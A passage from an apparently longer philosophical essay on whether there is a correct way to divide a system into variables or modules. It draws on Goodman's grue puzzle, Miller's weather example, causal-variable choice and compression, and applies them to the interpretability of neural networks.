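Even with the data fixed, people would have to agree on what counts as a short description. Sparse autoencoders favour short descriptions of activations, and parameter decomposition favours short descriptions of the weights needed for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues say their real goal is a short description of the computation, including how parts interact at a nonlinearity. Their proxies for this are a small number of parts, low rank and infrequent use, and they have no general measure of how simple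 a part's computation is.

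## Arguments about what could make one division correct

People can agree on which description of a system is shortest only if they agree on which terms are basic. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example that shows how hard it is to justify choosing one set of basic terms over another. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We will predict that emeralds first examined after 2050 will be green if we expect the pattern of green to continue, but blue if we expect the pattern of grue to continue.

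Whether the definition of a color word mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in grue's definition is not enough reason to reject it. Call a thing *bleen* if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green: a thing is green if someone examines it before 2050 and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

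We might also reply that an emerald's colour doesn't depend on whether anyone looks at it. If nobody had examined this emerald, it would still have been green, and so not grue. Warren (2021) explains that a speaker of the other language can likewise reply that the emerald would still have been grue if nobody had examined it, and so not green. Observation can't settle the matter, because nobody can look at an emerald to find out what colour it would have been unobserved. Schumacher and Westmoreland's time-dependent variables for a quantum universe create the same puzzle in physics.

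### Rankings and causes that change with the vocabulary

In 1974, David Miller gave a weather example that does not involve dates. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecast was cold, rainy and windy, and another was cold, dry and still. The first contains one mistake and the second three, so the first seems closer to the truth.

Now call the weather *Minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and *Arizonan* if it is hot and windy or cold and still. We can state any combination of hot, rainy and windy in terms of hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the reverse. As *Verisimilitude vindicated* sets out, the ranking changes:

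| | Hot, rainy, windy? | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| First forecast | no, yes, yes | no, no, no |
| Second forecast | no, no, no | no, yes, yes |

Minnesotan is the opposite of "hot XOR rainy", so this is the same kind of recoding as replacing bit a with c = a XOR b. A measure of closeness that stayed the same under every recoding of the eight possible states would have to treat all seven false forecasts as equally wrong, because we can label the states in any way we like.

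The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers pairs of particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, stay the same unless something moves them. The variables C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂ contain the same information. If the particles start at 2 and 3, changing one variable at a time has these effects:

| Action | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
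|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Set P₁ to 0 and leave P₂ alone | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Set C to 4 and leave D alone | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Moving one particle changes both C and D, and changing either C or D alone moves both particles.

If the two positions are independent and each have a variance of 1, the correlation between C and D is 0.8. Neither causes the other, and they have no hidden common cause. The positions are not their causes, because C and D are only another way of describing where the particles are. C and D therefore violate the usual form of the *causal Markov condition*, which requires variables with no causal connection to be independent.

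Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of other variables plus an outside influence. In matrix form, x = Bx + e, where B holds the weights and e the outside influences. If we change variables to y = Tx, then

y = TBT⁻¹y + Te

The new matrix TBT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as B, but it can have zeros in different places. These zeros show which variables have no direct effect on each other.

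Take two variables that influence each other equally:

x₁ = 0.5x₂ + e₁  and  x₂ = 0.5x₁ + e₂

For the plain sum s = x₁ + x₂, adding the equations gives s = 0.5s + e₁ + e₂, so s = 2(e₁ + e₂). For the difference d = x₁ − x₂, subtracting gives d = −0.5d + e₁ − e₂, so d = ⅔(e₁ − e₂). The causal graph for x₁ and x₂ has an arrow in each direction between them, but the graph for s and d has no arrows.

The two graphs also give different predictions for seemingly similar experiments that set one variable to 0. If e₁ is 3 and e₂ is 0, the system settles at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2, so s is 6 and d is 2. Setting x₁ to 0 makes x₂ fall to 0. Setting s to 0 leaves d at 2, so x₁ becomes 1 and x₂ becomes −1. Both predictions are correct because the two experiments change the system in different ways.

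Changing variables can also add arrows. Spirtes starts with a system in which A affects B but B does not affect A, and B = 3A + e. When he rewrites it in terms of 2A + B and A + 2B, each new variable depends on the other once the system has settled.

Eberhardt asks whether preferring simpler causal systems would help us choose. It would in Spirtes's example, since one arrow is simpler than a loop. But if the simplest graph is the one with the fewest arrows, we can remove the remaining arrow too by replacing B with B − 3A, which equals e, a quantity A does not affect. We can rewrite any settled linear system in terms of its outside influences in the same way, so a rule that always chose the fewest arrows would leave such systems with no causal relationships to study.

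### Changing one part at a time

A mechanic can replace a car's battery without touching its brakes, which seems a good reason to call them separate parts. Saha and colleagues applied the same standard when they silenced blocks of a network's coordinates. However, both descriptions of Spirtes's particles meet this standard, because each has its own set of changes that alter only one variable.

In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Mejia (2022) describe the problem as circular. To decide whether an action is an intervention on X, we must know whether it affected the other variables only through X or also directly. We need a causal model to answer that, but we wanted to use interventions to build that model. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* likewise observes that the notion of an intervention appears, at least initially, to be relative to a model.

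Physics may provide a non-circular reason to choose one set of variables. The two particles are in different places, so someone can push one of them by acting where it is. Lowering C by 3 while keeping D fixed requires moving the first particle down by 2 and the second up by 1 at the same moment. Setting C to a chosen value also requires knowing both positions. Spirtes argues that no mechanism could reliably change C alone, because no signal can travel between the particles faster than light. He accepts that this might make the positions the right variables in this example.

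He doubts that the argument covers most of the systems scientists study. A prediction about what would happen if C changed alone applies even if the change is accidental. Laws, drugs and therapies often change several things at once, and nobody knows beforehand which variables they will change separately. Many properties also have no separate locations. For example, inflation and national output describe the same economy, and a person's intelligence and personality belong to the same brain.

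The physical argument is weak for neural networks too, because a researcher can set the activity along a rotated direction to zero with a single matrix multiplication. Zanardi and colleagues describe an experimenter who can perform every operation and so has no reason to prefer any division, and the researcher is in a similar position.

Janzing and Mejia avoid the circularity by starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes the mechanism at only one variable. If the elementary actions are pushes on single particles, the variables are P₁ and P₂. If they are turns of two knobs on a machine, one for C and one for D, the variables are C and D. The division is then a fact about the system together with its controls, and different controls can give a different division.

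*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) suggests that Janzing and Mejia's requirement may be too restrictive. Suppose a patient's age affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and a doctor can change only the treatment. The doctor needs the obvious causal graph, but that graph fails the requirement because no available action changes the patient's age or how the outcome responds to age and treatment.

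### Woodward's criteria

Some variables are poor choices because the same change in them can have different effects depending on how it is made. Scientists once thought that high cholesterol caused heart attacks, but later found that one type, LDL, causes them and another, HDL, prevents them. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two. A drug that lowers the total by 20 units could do so by lowering LDL or by lowering HDL, with opposite effects on the heart.

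Spirtes gives a version in which a and b are bits and we record only c = a XOR b. Someone can change c by changing a while holding b fixed, or the reverse. The system is symmetrical, so neither is the natural meaning of "changing c". A randomised experiment on c would not reveal the ambiguity. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses a rule, adopted by several philosophers and statisticians, against using such variables as causes.

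James Woodward made this rule part of a longer list in 2016. According to Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward recommends choosing variables for which:

1. there is a clear answer about what would happen if we changed them;
2. changing them has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
3. we could in principle change each one independently of the others;
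4. the causal Markov condition, or something similar, holds;
5. causal relationships are as close to deterministic as possible;
6. these relationships remain stable when background conditions change;
7. the resulting graph represents causal dependencies accurately.

The list rules out total cholesterol, which fails the first two criteria. It also favours P₁ and P₂ over C and D, which fail the fourth because they are correlated but not causally connected. But this second result depends on how the particle pairs were produced. If a factory produced pairs in which C and D were independent and had equal variance, P₁ and P₂ would have a correlation of −0.8, and the fourth criterion would favour C and D.

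The Gaussian exception to Comon's theorem also applies. Spirtes notes that every linear Gaussian system has infinitely many sets of variables that satisfy the Markov condition. Every non-Gaussian linear system has at least one, so finding such a set is not evidence that the system has a special structure.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, criticises an earlier version of Woodward's theory for placing too few effective constraints on variables. She argues that the theory either fails to favour high-level explanations over low-level ones or favours them too strongly. The fifth and sixth criteria show how the second problem could arise. If a lamp responds to a switch, a timer and a motion sensor, we can define a variable that is 1 whenever something is present that will turn the lamp on. This variable has a deterministic and stable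 relationship to the lamp but explains almost nothing.

Woodward presents his criteria as means to causal explanation. Rice objects that scientists build models for many other purposes, for which the criteria give little guidance. Rice gives priority to a more basic constraint, the "tyranny of availability": scientists have to choose from the variables for which they have measurements, data and workable mathematics. We should therefore describe the chosen variables as the best available and be cautious about calling them the most natural. This caution applies to the neuron axes, which appeal to researchers partly because they are easy to measure.

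### Natural properties and the physical machine

Some philosophers think that some properties are objectively more natural than others. David Lewis in 1983 and Theodore Sider in 2011 looked for the most natural ones in a final, fundamental physics. On this view, green is a more natural property than grue even if everyone uses the word "grue" instead of "green". Lewis also allowed other properties to be natural to a lesser degree, depending on how easily we can define them in fundamental terms.

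Rice argues that this approach is little help to working scientists, because nobody has a final physics and judgements about which properties would appear in it rest largely on philosophers' intuitions. Woodward and the philosopher Robert Batterman had also raised both points. Rice adds that the approach seems to require reducing the properties of biology and other sciences to those of physics before we can judge them.

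Even if we had the final physics, Lewis's standard might not identify the variables that help us understand a neural network. Suppose two computers run the same language model, but the second stores a rotated copy of the residual stream, with the weights adjusted to compensate. On the first computer, the electrical charges in certain memory cells represent the coordinate h₁. On the second, the corresponding cells represent s, so h₁ needs a longer physical definition than s. Lewis's standard could therefore favour h₁ on one machine and s on the other, although both machines give the same outputs. Someone repairing the hardware might accept that result, but someone who wants to know how the model processes language would have good reason to reject it.

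Batterman looks for evidence in current science that some variables are natural. He studies materials with many interacting particles and argues that the right variables describe structures at scales between those of atoms and the whole object. His evidence includes the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which links a material's spontaneous fluctuations with its response to a small disturbance. He takes the theorem to show that these intermediate structures are real. Rice replies that most sciences have no comparable theorem, and that biologists use the same mathematical techniques where there is little hope of showing that the variables are natural.

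Goodman's own solution to the grue puzzle relied on the record of past use. "Green" is *entrenched*, because people have often used it to make successful predictions, and "grue" is not. But every successful prediction about the emeralds examined so far would also have succeeded if stated in terms of grue, so a community that had always spoken of grue would have an equally good record for it.

Agreement between observers is limited evidence that a division is correct, because people with the same eyes, instruments and education may choose the same variables for reasons that have little to do with the system. Even the theorem on natural latents assumes that observers divide the data into the same chunks.

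### Compression and real patterns

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a bit-by-bit list. This test does not depend on fundamental physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a similar idea to define structure. For example, we can reproduce a long record of an ideal pendulum's position from one equation and its starting conditions, but a record of random noise has no such summary. They add that explanations are a special kind of compression. A zip file is shorter than the original document, but it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the document.

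The test can distinguish between divisions. Consider a linear recurrent network of 256 neurons, with a matrix of 65,536 weights that turns each state into the next. If the network consists of two separate modules of 128 dimensions each, we need only 32,768 weights to describe what happens inside them. We also have to say where the modules are:

| Location of the modules | Numbers for the weights | Numbers for the location | Total |
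|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 65,536 | 0 | 65,536 |
| Two groups of neurons | 32,768 | a list of the neurons in each group | about 32,768 |
| Two perpendicular subspaces | 32,768 | 16,384 | 49,152 |
| Two slanted subspaces | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |

Dividing the network into groups of neurons or perpendicular subspaces makes its description much shorter. Dividing it into slanted subspaces does not shorten the description, which fits the earlier finding that almost every linear system separates if we allow slanted axes. An analyst who received only a rotated copy of the network would also prefer the divided description whenever the modules occupied perpendicular subspaces. This analyst and one who had the original network could therefore agree on the division even if they disagreed on the length of the description.

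Compression does not always determine a single division. For example, the rule that flips both a and b can be described equally briefly as "a flips and c stays the same" or as "b flips and c stays the same". Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, and that there might be no further fact about which pattern was right.

Description length also depends on the language. A standard theorem limits this effect. In any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. Suppose the translator is 300 bits long in either direction. If two divisions take 900 and 1,000 bits to describe in one language, they could take 1,200 and 700 bits in the other. The first division is certain to have the shorter description in both languages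 only if its description is more than 600 bits shorter in the first language.

More data usually makes this fixed amount unimportant. A model that saves 0.01 bits per observation will save 1,000 bits after 100,000 observations. But two descriptions related by an invertible change of variables make the same predictions, so neither gains an advantage as the data accumulate. Their lengths differ only in the number of bits needed to state the rules and the variables.

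The size of the system therefore matters. In the network of 256 neurons, the perpendicular division saves 16,384 numbers, or 131,072 bits if each number takes 8 bits, which outweighs any ordinary difference between languages. For two neurons, a division only reduces four numbers to three, and the 8 bits saved could easily be fewer than the bits needed to explain how to rotate the axes. We could also invent a language in which a single symbol stands for a preferred division, just as Goodman's language has a single word for grue. The theorem still holds for that language, but the translator has to be long enough to define the symbol.

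### Divisions for a purpose

Philosophers who study mechanisms, such as Stuart Glennan and Carl Craver, hold that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. To explain how the body delivers oxygen, we divide it into lungs, heart, blood and vessels. To explain how it controls its temperature, we need sweat glands, muscles that shiver, a region of the brain that detects heat, and the blood vessels in the skin. Each division is correct for its own phenomenon, and blood vessels appear in both. Rice describes Angela Potochnik's related view that a model should include the variables that contribute to the causal pattern its audience wants to understand.

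This pluralism fits the earlier network, where tasks A and B favoured the division into x and y, while tasks C and D favoured x + y and x − y. Under pluralism, we don't have to decide which pair of modules the network really has.

Pluralism need not make every division correct for something, though this is a common worry. Once we have chosen a phenomenon, a proposed division can still fail. If silencing the supposed module for task A also ruins task B, the proposal is wrong, whatever its author hoped to find. Some pairs of tasks have no good division, as Saha and colleagues found for comparing two stimuli with and without a delay.

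It is harder to say which phenomena are worth explaining. We describe phenomena in variables too, so our choice of phenomena can depend on our choice of variables. One researcher might ask why a network responds to motion, and another why it responds to the sum of motion and colour. Preferring the division that explains more of what the network does may not identify one correct division, because anyone can add tasks that use such sums to the phenomena to be explained.

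A single phenomenon can also have several explanations. A network could compute XOR using any of 11 pairs of intermediate bits, so specifying XOR as the phenomenon to explain does not identify which pair the network uses.

### Relative claims that are true for everyone

All these answers make the correct division depend on a set of controls, a list of criteria, a language or a phenomenon. This does not make it a matter of opinion. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second, her speed is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both statements are true for everyone. Her speed depends on the frame of reference, but not on anyone's beliefs or preferences.

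Claims about modules can have the same form. For the two neurons that trade activations, separating h₁ from h₂ gives a Q score of −0.5, and separating s from d gives 0.5. An analyst has to accept both scores, whether they prefer neurons or rotated directions. Two analysts with different preferences disagree only if they say that the system is or is not modular without specifying the variables.

Philosophers have answered Miller in a similar way. Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, rejects Miller's demand that a ranking of theories survive translation into another vocabulary. *Verisimilitude vindicated* measures closeness to the truth relative to a stated set of basic concepts. The first forecast is closer when the basic concepts are hot, rainy and windy, and the second is closer when they are hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. These rankings are consistent, but someone who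 knows both may still not know which forecast to rely on when deciding whether to take an umbrella. His purpose, rather than either ranking, gives him a reason to use the variable "rainy", because an umbrella's usefulness depends on whether it rains and not on whether the weather is Minnesotan.

Naming the variables and the measure therefore makes a claim about modules testable. It also lets people look for facts that hold in every description. For example, Eberhardt's two matrices have the same eigenvalues even though their causal graphs differ. Similarly, observers on the train and the platform agree about how fast the passenger is approaching the next carriage.

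Comparing modularity to speed, which depends on the frame of reference, does not tell us which variables to use. Physicists agree on which frames are allowed and how to convert a speed from one to another, but researchers who look for modules have no such agreement about variables. A conclusion that holds under every rotation of the variables may fail under changes that skew or curve the axes.

Modularity can depend on the choice of variables even if some variables are privileged. Speed depends on the frame of reference, but the solar system's masses and motions single out one frame, in which its total momentum is zero. Astronomers find that frame convenient for calculating orbits, though someone landing a spacecraft on Mars would sensibly measure speed relative to Mars. A network's weights and activations could similarly single out a set of variables, but an analyst would still need a reason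 to use those variables for a particular question.
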